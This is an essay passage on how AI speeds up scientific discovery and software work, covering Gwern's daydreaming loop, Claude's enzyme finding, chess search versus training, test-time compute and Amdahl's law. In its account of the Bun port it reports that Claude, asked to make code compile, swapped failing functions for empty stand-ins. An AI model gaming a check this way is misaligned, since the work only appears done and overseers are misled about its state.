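### Half a trillion pairs

A system that has stored a million findings can pair them in

1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 = 499,999,500,000

ways, or about 500 billion. Storage makes all of these pairs available without marking the useful ones. A person who gave each pair one second would need almost 16,000 years. A million copies of a model working at the same pace would finish in under six days, so parallel computation can deal with the number of pairs.

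Judging the pairs is harder. Suppose that 5,000 of them lead to something useful, and that a model recognises every one but wrongly approves one useless pair in 10,000. It would approve 50 million useless pairs, and a laboratory testing its suggestions would have to try about 10,000 for each success. For half of the suggestions to be good, the model could wrongly approve only one useless pair in 100 million.

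Checking only pairs of findings that share a middle term, as Swanson did, makes the search smaller. If each finding shares a specific middle term with 100 others, only 50 million pairs remain. But a search for shared terms misses connections between fields that use different words for the same thing, and a language model has an advantage in finding these. Noahpinion quotes a theoretical physicist who asks GPT whether a concept exists in other disciplines and gets a list of fields with the name each one uses. The matches come from the model's stored knowledge. The physicist supplies the concept and still has to judge whether the matches are real.

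Choosing a problem first narrows the search even more, because pairing one problem with a million findings gives only a million pairs. Noahpinion also describes a Google paper in which a model used theorems from geometry and measure theory (the mathematics of size and volume) to make progress on questions about algorithms. The link came from the model's wide knowledge, but people chose the problems, checked every proof and decided which results were new.

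### Patel's puzzle

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), he says that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much as they have would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. In April 2025 he still knew of no discovery by a model. This is a problem for Noah Smith's thesis, since models had the memory and seemed to reason fairly well.

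The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he was less sure. The joke has some merit, because chatbots respond to the questions they receive and hardly anyone asks for a link between two unrelated fields. The software engineer Sean Goedecke considers two other explanations. One is that models may need to do physical experiments, though he points out that this wouldn't explain the lack of progress in mathematics at the time. The other is that perhaps nobody had yet built software that organises a model's work around having ideas, as coding agents organise it around programming.

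*LLM Daydreaming*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives a more detailed answer. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters once training ends, so the model can't learn from its own work. Gwern compares the model to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who has made a major discovery. A model also computes only when someone gives it a prompt, whereas people keep thinking when they have no task and can have an idea about something they last considered years ago.

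This explanation depends on the difference between a knowledge store and working memory. A model may have learned from one paper that A causes B and from another that B affects C, without ever combining the two facts. To combine them, it has to use both in the same piece of reasoning, and usually something in the prompt has to bring them up. Unless someone saves the conclusion, the model has to work it out again next time.

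Gwern proposes a "day-dreaming loop" to fill the gap:

1. A program picks two stored facts or ideas at random.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with something else.

The fourth step turns a useful pair into a single item that can be combined with a third, so the loop does not need to try groups of three or more directly. This step is also relevant to fishing out. Gwern cites a model by the economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones) in which each new idea creates so many new combinations that innovation can continue even after the easy ideas have been found.

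Almost all the combinations would be useless, so the loop would be expensive. Gwern puts the rough upper limit at 20 times the ordinary computing cost, which few users would pay for an occasional insight. Gwern presents the loop as an illustration and admits to not knowing how the brain does this, so it's better read as a proposed experiment than an established account of human creativity.

The critic is the weakest part of Gwern's proposal. Gwern relies on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, as puns are, but Swanson could not have learned whether fish oil worked just by thinking about it. That took a placebo-controlled trial with 32 patients. Gwern also recognises that a search this large may turn up ideas that pass only because of the critic's blind spots.

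### What the results of 2026 changed

Patel's original statement is now out of date. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared rates of discovery in several fields in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). The clearest rise was in the discovery of software security flaws. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in about the first seven months of 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. METR thinks mathematical discovery has probably sped up too, although this is hard to measure. Some of the mathematical results connected different fields, such as one that applied algebraic number theory to Erdős's question about unit distances.

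METR mentions a change in training as one explanation. Earlier models learned mostly from human-written text, while newer ones also learn from whether their answers work. A program can test a security flaw or check a formal proof, so a model can discard bad ideas without waiting for a person. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the critic's accuracy mattered more than the size of the store.

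But easy checking can't be the whole explanation. METR also tracked seven measures of progress in algorithmic efficiency, including the time it takes to train a small language model. These results are easy to check as well, yet METR found no clear acceleration in any of them. It calls this "somewhat of a puzzle" and suggests that companies may be keeping their improvements secret, or that people have spent much more on looking for security flaws.

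The results of 2026 count against Gwern's suggestion that the lack of continual learning might alone answer Patel's puzzle, at least for problems that somebody has already stated. They are weaker evidence about daydreaming, because in the best-known cases a person gave the model a problem. METR warns that even a very general prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. The puzzle therefore remains for connections that nobody has asked for, particularly in medicine, where a computer can't check the result.

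### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, presented in February 2025, has something in common with Gwern's loop, but it starts from a research question written by a scientist. Some instances of Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses and others criticise them. A tournament then compares the hypotheses, and the system revises or combines the best. Genewein and colleagues include such tournaments, used to find new uses for existing drugs, in a list of expensive AI work that almost anyone might be able to afford if computing costs keep falling.

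In one test the system suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists reviewed the suggestions, and some of the drugs then inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. But many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish never help a patient. It is also hard to say how much the system contributed, because people helped choose which drugs to test.

In a better-known test, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system why certain pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells appear in so many species. Within two days, its top hypothesis was that the shells can attach to tails from different viruses, as the team had already confirmed in experiments but had not published. The tail determines which bacteria a shell can enter.

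The system had not seen those experiments, but it had the team's 2023 paper, which described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Much of the answer was therefore in the literature, and the question directed the system towards it. Ranking the right hypothesis first still took some judgement. The scientists could recognise that hypothesis at once because they knew the answer, but another team would have had to test the suggestions in the laboratory.

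### Repeats in the DNA of a virus

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's scientists gave only "high-level direction". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a second gene of unknown function and a row of repeated DNA sequences. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

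For *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the study behind the announcement, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The search took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and selected 20 for closer study, work that would take an expert weeks or months.

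SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* explains that the agents' instructions were to look for unknown genes beside the enzyme and did not mention repeats. One agent sent another to examine the DNA just before the genes. The second agent loaded the DNA as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T and recorded that it could see the repeats by eye. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists.

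The agent noticed an oddity in the data rather than joining two published claims as Swanson did, but its material was also public. Infobae reports that other researchers had published the genome of one of these viruses in 2021 and identified the enzyme, without describing the repeats or the neighbouring gene.

A follow-up test in the same study comes close to isolating the effect of working memory. Yoon and colleagues gave seven of Anthropic's models the same DNA and asked them to describe the system. With the DNA in the prompt, the four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the models had to open the DNA from files with analysis tools, one of the four detected the repeats in only 32% of attempts. Infobae reports that in 39% of its attempts with files, that model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat, which would account for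 more than half of its failures. The model's stored knowledge was the same in both conditions, so its success depended on whether the DNA reached its context window.

Luck also mattered. Anthropic ran the search ten more times with the same instructions, and none of the runs found the repeats. The agents may have examined other candidates, or used tools on this one without reading the DNA directly. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate as high as one in four, or far lower. A company that can afford many searches can make up for a low rate by running more copies of the agents, provided somebody recognises the result worth pursuing.

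Biologists don't yet know how important the system is. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who read the draft, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". Laboratory work led by people showed that cells copy the row of repeats into short RNA molecules. In CRISPR, such molecules guide an enzyme to its target. But the gaps between the repeats are several times longer than in CRISPR, and the team has not shown that this enzyme is active or what the system does for the virus.

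Soon after the announcement, a group at the University of Copenhagen disputed that Claude had made the discovery independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that one of the group's scientists said they had been sharing their research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. If the group described the repeats to Claude and those conversations entered its training data, Claude might have been recalling what the group had told it.

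The other evidence makes simple recall less likely. A model that had learned about the system from the Copenhagen group should have found it again in at least some of the ten reruns of the search. Several models could also easily see the repeats in the DNA once it was in the prompt, so an agent didn't need a hint to notice them. But a hint could still have made this group of viruses seem worth a closer look. Ruling that out would require knowing what the group told Claude and whether Anthropic trained the model on it.

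In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers used a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. A system can therefore find such patterns without having read any biology papers, although seeing why they might matter takes knowledge of biology. If the Copenhagen group's account is right, people had reached much the same finding before Claude did, so Claude's only advantage may have been its search speed.

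## Chess engines and reasoning models, where extra computation replaces judgement

Chess provides the longest record of how much fast search helps. A chess program can examine many sequences of moves, or it can judge positions well and examine few. Programmers have combined the two approaches in different proportions since the 1990s, and the results show how far extra computation can make up for weaker judgement.

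### Deep Blue, Stockfish and AlphaZero

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second. A paper by its engineers, also titled *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), gives an average of 126 million for the longer searches of that match. The machine tried out sequences of moves and replies, then scored the resulting positions with a human-designed formula that covered more than 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces and king safety.

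An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The engineers more than doubled the number of chess chips for the rematch, but they thought the search was already good enough and spent most of the time between the matches on the formula for scoring positions. Better judgement, as well as extra computation, therefore contributed to Deep Blue's win in the rematch.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, got its judgement by playing against itself. Its neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability *p* for each possible move, and a prediction *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then searches by following one line of play after another, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. Training reduces the error

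(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where *z* is the actual result of the game and *π* is the share of the search that went to each move. (A further term keeps the parameters small.) The first part teaches the network to predict who will win. The second teaches it to prefer at first glance the moves that it previously took a search to find. The next search then starts from better judgement and finds better moves, which the network learns in turn.

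*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest. Critics said the limit of one minute per move had hurt Stockfish, so DeepMind played a longer match with three hours a game. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*).

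DeepMind also gave AlphaZero less time than Stockfish. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, while examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. Stockfish outscored AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

These ratios exaggerate the saving in computation, because AlphaZero searched fewer positions but judged each one with a large neural network, which does far more arithmetic per position than a hand-written formula. It also ran on four specialised chips, after training that used 5,000 of them to generate games.

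Stockfish's developers later combined the two approaches. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a small neural network that scores positions inside the engine's ordinary search. A typical move changes only some of the network's inputs, so the engine recalculates only the affected parts. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined half as many positions a second as the old one. It was still clearly stronger in the developers' 60,000-game test, although there was little difference in a 600-game tournament on chess.com.

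The developers removed the hand-written formula altogether in Stockfish 16.1. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18, released in 2026, searches more than 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average. Much of its judgement comes from a slower engine, the open-source Leela Chess Zero, which is modelled on AlphaZero and evaluated over 100 billion of the positions used to train Stockfish.

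### A grandmaster without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to build a chess engine that doesn't search during play. They had Stockfish 16 rate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion ratings. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the ratings. In a game, the transformer rates each legal move once and plays the one it rates highest. It can't rely on memorised positions, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

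The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

Stockfish had done the searching in advance, to produce the ratings in the training data. A single copy would have needed 8,864 days, or more than 24 years, to produce them. The network learned from these ratings how to judge new positions.

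These Elo ratings predict results. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included the same networks with and without search.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
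|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest transformer | 2299 | none |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | none | 2935 |

Adding a search of 400 simulated lines raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 Elo points and Leela's by 440, so Leela with search should score about 93% against Leela without it. The network stays the same, so this is a fairly clean measure of what search adds. But Leela without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with it, so better judgement was worth almost as much as search, at least when the search was this small.

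The transformer also saw only the current position and had no record of its plan, so in a completely won game it could switch between different ways of winning and never finish. Here it lacked memory more than judgement. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in some such positions, so the transformer's play on Lichess involved some search.

### The price of search in training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method and tested some of them with searches of different sizes. On a 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth of the computation during the game to play equally well. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to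 a single position.

A program that examines 225 positions before each move could therefore get by with 15 after ten times the training, and with one after a hundred times. Whether that saves anything depends on how much the program plays. Suppose that training costs 1,000,000 units and the search costs one unit per move. Ten times the training costs 9,000,000 units more and saves 14/15 of a unit on every move, so it pays for itself after

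9,000,000 ÷ (14/15) ≈ 9.6 million moves

Training is the better use of computation for a program that millions of people use every day, but search takes much less computation to solve one hard problem that nobody will need to solve again. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move only in the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's judgement across all the positions that might arise.

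His exchange rate comes from one simple game on a small board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but that finding does not test the exchange rate.

Outside games, search also suffers from prediction errors. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that chess has misled people because its rules are simple and both players see everything. An engine can compute exactly what position a move will produce, but a company can't predict exactly how a new product will affect its sales. If a program predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, a 20-step plan goes as predicted only 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>), and searching more plans doesn't correct those errors.

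A reader of the essay replied that chess engines can't calculate to the end of the game either and have always relied on rules of thumb, which AlphaZero learned for itself. That is a good answer to the claim that chess needs only calculation, but AlphaZero learned its rules of thumb from millions of games under exact rules, and most practical work can't be simulated that way.

### Serial steps and parallel copies

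Language models now use extra computation in a way that resembles search. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers and reads them back as it goes. A developer can let one copy write for longer, which adds serial steps, or run many copies on the same problem, which adds parallel computation.

Copies help only with the part of a job that they can divide. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in order and *N* copies share the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

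1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes how the steps that must be done in series limit the speedup from working in parallel. If a tenth of the work must be done in series, 1,000 copies work about 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of copies can reach ten times.

Deep Blue lost much of its capacity when it divided its search among many chips. Its 480 chips could each examine at least 2 million positions a second, or 960 million in total, but the machine averaged only 13% of that in the 1997 match. The chips probably spent a lot of time waiting, because other processors had to search the first few moves and hand out the resulting positions before the chips could begin.

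Some calculations seem impossible to divide. One example is to start with 3, square it, keep the last two digits, and repeat a million times. Each step needs the previous result, so running a second copy doesn't help. But the sequence begins 3, 9, 81, 61, 21, 41, 81, and then the same four numbers keep repeating. Anyone who notices this can skip almost a million steps and work out that the millionth squaring gives 21. Cryptographers use a version with enormous numbers, for which nobody knows a shortcut without secret information, to lock a message for a chosen length of time.

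A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many serial steps it can do before it produces the next word. The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved, under realistic limits on numerical precision, that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems within reach of circuits with a fixed number of layers. Their paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time if the number of steps they write before answering may grow as a polynomial of the question's length (its square or cube, for example).

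Suppose somebody repeatedly swaps five numbered cups and asks for their final order. If a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits is right, no transformer can answer correctly at once for every list of swaps, however long. A transformer can answer correctly if it first writes down the order after each swap. But the written order also works as memory, so a model that reasons for longer gains storage as well as serial steps.

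The theory concerns what a transformer could do with the right parameters, but training may not find them. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a chess transformer while keeping its total size the same. It solved 79.5% of a set of puzzles with 8 layers and 81.3% with 16, but the additional serial steps from going to 32 layers didn't help, and it solved 79.5%.

### Longer thinking and more attempts

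Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, could make a language model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On a 30-question American mathematics competition from 2024, this raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The improvement levelled off as they extended the reasoning further, and too many extensions could send the model into repetitive loops. The gain was only two questions, but extra knowledge can't explain it, because the model's parameters, and therefore its stored knowledge, didn't change.

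More attempts made a larger difference for another model on the same questions. DeepSeek (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that its R1-Zero model answered 71.0% correctly on average with one attempt. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the figure to 86.7%. During training, R1-Zero's score had risen from 15.6% to 71.0% as its reasoning grew much longer. That rise can't be attributed to length alone, because training also changed the model's parameters.

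Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. If each of three copies is independently right 60% of the time, and the wrong copies all agree with one another, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35%.

A reliable checker is more useful than a vote, because one correct attempt is then enough. With a success rate of *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

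1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, fifty independent attempts give it a 92% chance of solving it at least once. Extra attempts help little when a problem is far beyond the model's ability, as was the case for most of the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra tried.

Jones found a similar pattern in Hex, where a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two-thirds of the games. If two players draw random numbers and one draws twice as many, that player also has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. Perhaps extra computation in Hex mostly gives a program more strategies to choose from, though Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

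Longer reasoning can also do harm. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) collected tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, even though they had all the information they needed. In one kind of task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, given an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit, and asked how many fruits there are. Such details distracted the Claude models in the study more as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models were less distracted but tended to treat a simple question as a famous puzzle that it resembled. Some of the tasks seem to have been designed to cause errors, and newer models may handle them better.

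### Hutter's argument about faster minds

Marcus Hutter, a co-author of DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing power, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rapidly rises far beyond the human level. He points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not has more time to think but receives less information per thought. He suspects that thinking can do only so much with a fixed amount of information.

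Suppose a machine has to identify a number between 1 and 1,000 and may ask one yes-or-no question an hour. A machine that tries the numbers one by one needs about 500 hours on average. One that spends time working out better questions can halve the possibilities with each answer and finish in ten hours, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Once it has found those questions, thinking a million times faster saves almost no time. Experiments and other delays outside the computer impose the same kind of limit.

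Chess avoids this limit. The board and the record of the game contain everything relevant, so an engine can keep calculating without outside information. AlphaZero produced its own training data from the rules alone. Proofs in Lean are similar, since a computer can check each attempt. Hutter's point about information is therefore weakest in games and mathematics, where machines have made some of their most impressive gains.

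Hutter's other point, that speed is not the same as intelligence, holds even in chess. If the chess transformer ran on a chip a thousand times faster, it would play the same moves sooner, because it has no way to use the extra time. Stockfish could use that time to search further, and a spectator who saw only the moves might conclude that it had become more intelligent. Jones's exchange rate makes the boundary between speed and intelligence harder to draw, since training and search can produce equally strong play. Hutter himself accepts that the boundary is not clear.

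In the fruit questions, the models had enough information but gave weight to the wrong part of it. Hutter's argument about information doesn't cover this problem. A faster mind needs judgement about which thoughts to pursue and when to stop, and extra speed doesn't supply it.

Hutter also doubts the value of adding more minds. He writes that extra copies may help a society invent things faster but don't make any individual copy more intelligent, and he sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and its quality. DeepSeek's 64 attempts are a partial counterexample, because a vote among them did better than a typical single attempt, though a vote can only choose an answer that at least one attempt found.

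## A code port in eleven days, and what speed leaves unchanged

A chess engine never waits for anything outside the computer, but most work involves waiting for experiments to finish or for people to approve decisions. Software development is somewhere in between. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI to move Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have taken about a year.

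Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. His estimate is therefore not independent, but he published an hour-by-hour record of the project, which helps show what the machine's speed contributed.

### From Zig to Rust

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to specify when to release each piece of memory. If they forget, the program gradually uses more memory, and if they release the same piece twice, it may crash. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner wanted a nearly literal translation, so that the new code would be easy to compare with the old.

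He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which saved them in a guide for other copies to follow. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two checked it for mistakes and another corrected them.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows of this kind, with as many as 64 copies working at once. In the first nine hours of the record, the copies added more than 750,000 lines of code, none of which worked yet. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. Next they ran Bun's existing tests. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and by 14 May Bun passed every test on Linux, Mac and Windows.

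### Copies, writing speed and tests

If 64 copies had worked for the full 11 days, they would have spent 64 × 11 × 24 = 16,896 hours on the port. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year. The true total for the copies was lower, because 64 was the peak and the machine stalled or crashed several times. But even if only a third were working on average, they spent nearly as many hours as the engineers would have. The port probably took days instead of a year mainly because so many copies worked around the clock, a gain from parallel computation more than from serial speed.

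At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute in total, or 20 each, whereas the engineers would have averaged about 1.5 lines a minute each over the year. The copies wrote most of the first draft in less than a day. Compiling, testing and repairing it took most of the other ten days, so even instant writing would have saved little more time.

Running many copies also caused problems. Early on, copies that shared a folder undid one another's changes, and one slow file search could hold up the whole machine for minutes.

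The tests made this much parallel work useful. They ran nearly 1.4 million separate checks on Linux. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so the tests worked on the Rust version without being translated, and a copy could check a repair without asking anyone. A person reading the million new lines at 500 lines an hour would have needed 2,000 hours, or a working year. Sumner read many of the lines himself but relied mostly on the tests and the reviewing copies.

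People had spent years writing those tests and the original program, which together specified what the new program should do. A team building something new has neither. So the port is good evidence that AI can do a well-specified job quickly, but weak evidence of how quickly it could invent a program like Bun.

The tests also missed some bugs. Sumner counts 19 bugs that the port introduced, mostly where similar code behaves differently in the two languages. In one case, a check in the Zig code also added a file to a list. Rust leaves checks of that kind out of the version built for users, so the file never reached the list. Test versions kept the check, so they worked correctly.

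People still had to notice when the copies were solving the wrong problem. When Sumner asked Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some of the functions with errors with empty stand-ins. The code would then compile without doing its job. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The project still needed work after the code was finished. After 14 May, Sumner's team went through 11 rounds of security review and began continuous automated testing of Bun's parsers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found on 19 July that Anthropic's Claude Code already ran on the Rust version, but other users could get that version only as a preview. By then, the wait for a full release had lasted six times as long as the port.

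### More code and few extra releases

A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found a similar gap between writing software and releasing it. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used its AI coding tools.

The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable because some developers might have been using AI privately. The study covered the 11 weeks before adoption and the 30 weeks after. The table gives the increases in weeks 21 to 30 for two kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and agents that write and edit code while the developer watches.

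| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues add together the effects of successive tools. Autocomplete and supervised agents raise commits by about 140% and releases by about 30%. Agents that work alone bring the increase in commits to 180%, the figure most often compared with the 30%. But those agents can't release software, and the study has no estimate of their effect on releases. It is therefore fairer to compare 140% with 30%, which is still a large gap.

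Developers may adopt a tool just as they become busier, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. Adopting one had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted the other, Docker, though some of that increase may be a real benefit of the software. The rise in commits after developers adopted AI agents is much too large for this bias to explain. The figure for releases is less certain, because it is smaller and comes only from the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption.

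The study's explanation is that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed to check it, combine it and prepare it for users. In its mathematical model, if AI could supply unlimited code but people did the next stage at their old pace, output at that stage would grow by a factor of at most

(1 − *w*)<sup>*r*/(*r* − 1)</sup>

Here *w* measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and *r* measures how easily extra input from that earlier stage can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data is *w* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.25, which gives a limit of 1.59, or a 59% increase. Autocomplete increased the number of files changed by 51%, close to this limit. Supervised agents produced a 187% increase, far above the limit, probably because they also help with the next stage. The limit therefore depends on how people currently divide the work, and it changes as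 AI takes over more stages.

Even the software that developers did release gained few extra users. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, but writing code faster wouldn't solve the second problem.

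### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

Biology adds physical delays. In the GPT-5 experiment that Noah Smith cites, OpenAI and Ginkgo tried to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA, which carries the instructions for the protein, with the contents of broken-up bacteria and various salts, sugars and other chemicals. These ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

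*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared them on plastic plates and measured the amount of protein by its glow, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. The project tested 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six months, though the number varied greatly from round to round.

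The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method. GPT-5 was not responsible for the whole saving. Before the fourth round, it received internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the best existing recipe. Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can say how much each change contributed because so many were made at once. The project also did not compare GPT-5's choices with those of a human expert or a conventional search program given the same robots.

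GPT-5's stored knowledge was clearly useful. The model suggested several ingredients that made the published recipe cheap before it saw that recipe. But OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) cautions that the project optimised only one protein and still needed experienced people to handle the materials.

The six rounds took a month each on average, and the last three took about 20 days each. Most mixtures had to react for 20 hours, so the reactions would have taken only five days in total if every mixture in a round had run at once. The rest of the six months covered everything else, including preparing chemicals, improving the extract and waiting for machines that other projects were using. More robots and better organisation could shorten much of that time. Even if GPT-5 had planned each round instantly, most reactions would still have taken 20 hours.

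### Amdahl's law for a whole project

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from running many copies in parallel, also applies when only one part of a project gets faster. The parts that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can be finished.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 40 thinking and 60 waiting for experiments and approvals. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.4 days, but the waiting still takes 60, so the project takes 60.4 days and is about 1.66 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times faster.

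If *r* is one half, the coding study's formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *w*), which is Amdahl's limit for a project in which a share *w* of the work takes no time. The study's estimate of *r* is lower, so the limit is tighter. With *w* at 0.75, the maximum gain is fourfold under Amdahl's formula but only 1.59-fold under the fitted model.

The calculation assumes that the other 60 days stay the same. If a project avoids half of them, it takes 30.4 days and becomes 3.3 times faster. If it avoids nine-tenths, it takes 6.4 days and becomes almost 16 times faster. Once thinking takes less than half a day, only reducing the waiting can make a large difference.

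### Whether better thinking can shorten the waiting

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and physicists may lack data that only a larger particle accelerator could provide. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits delay the use of inventions, and nobody can get around the laws of physics.

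Amodei still thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if the parts that AI doesn't speed up take no more than a tenth of the original time. His forecast therefore requires many of the delays on his list to shrink. He expects some to shrink over time, for instance if scientists find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals.

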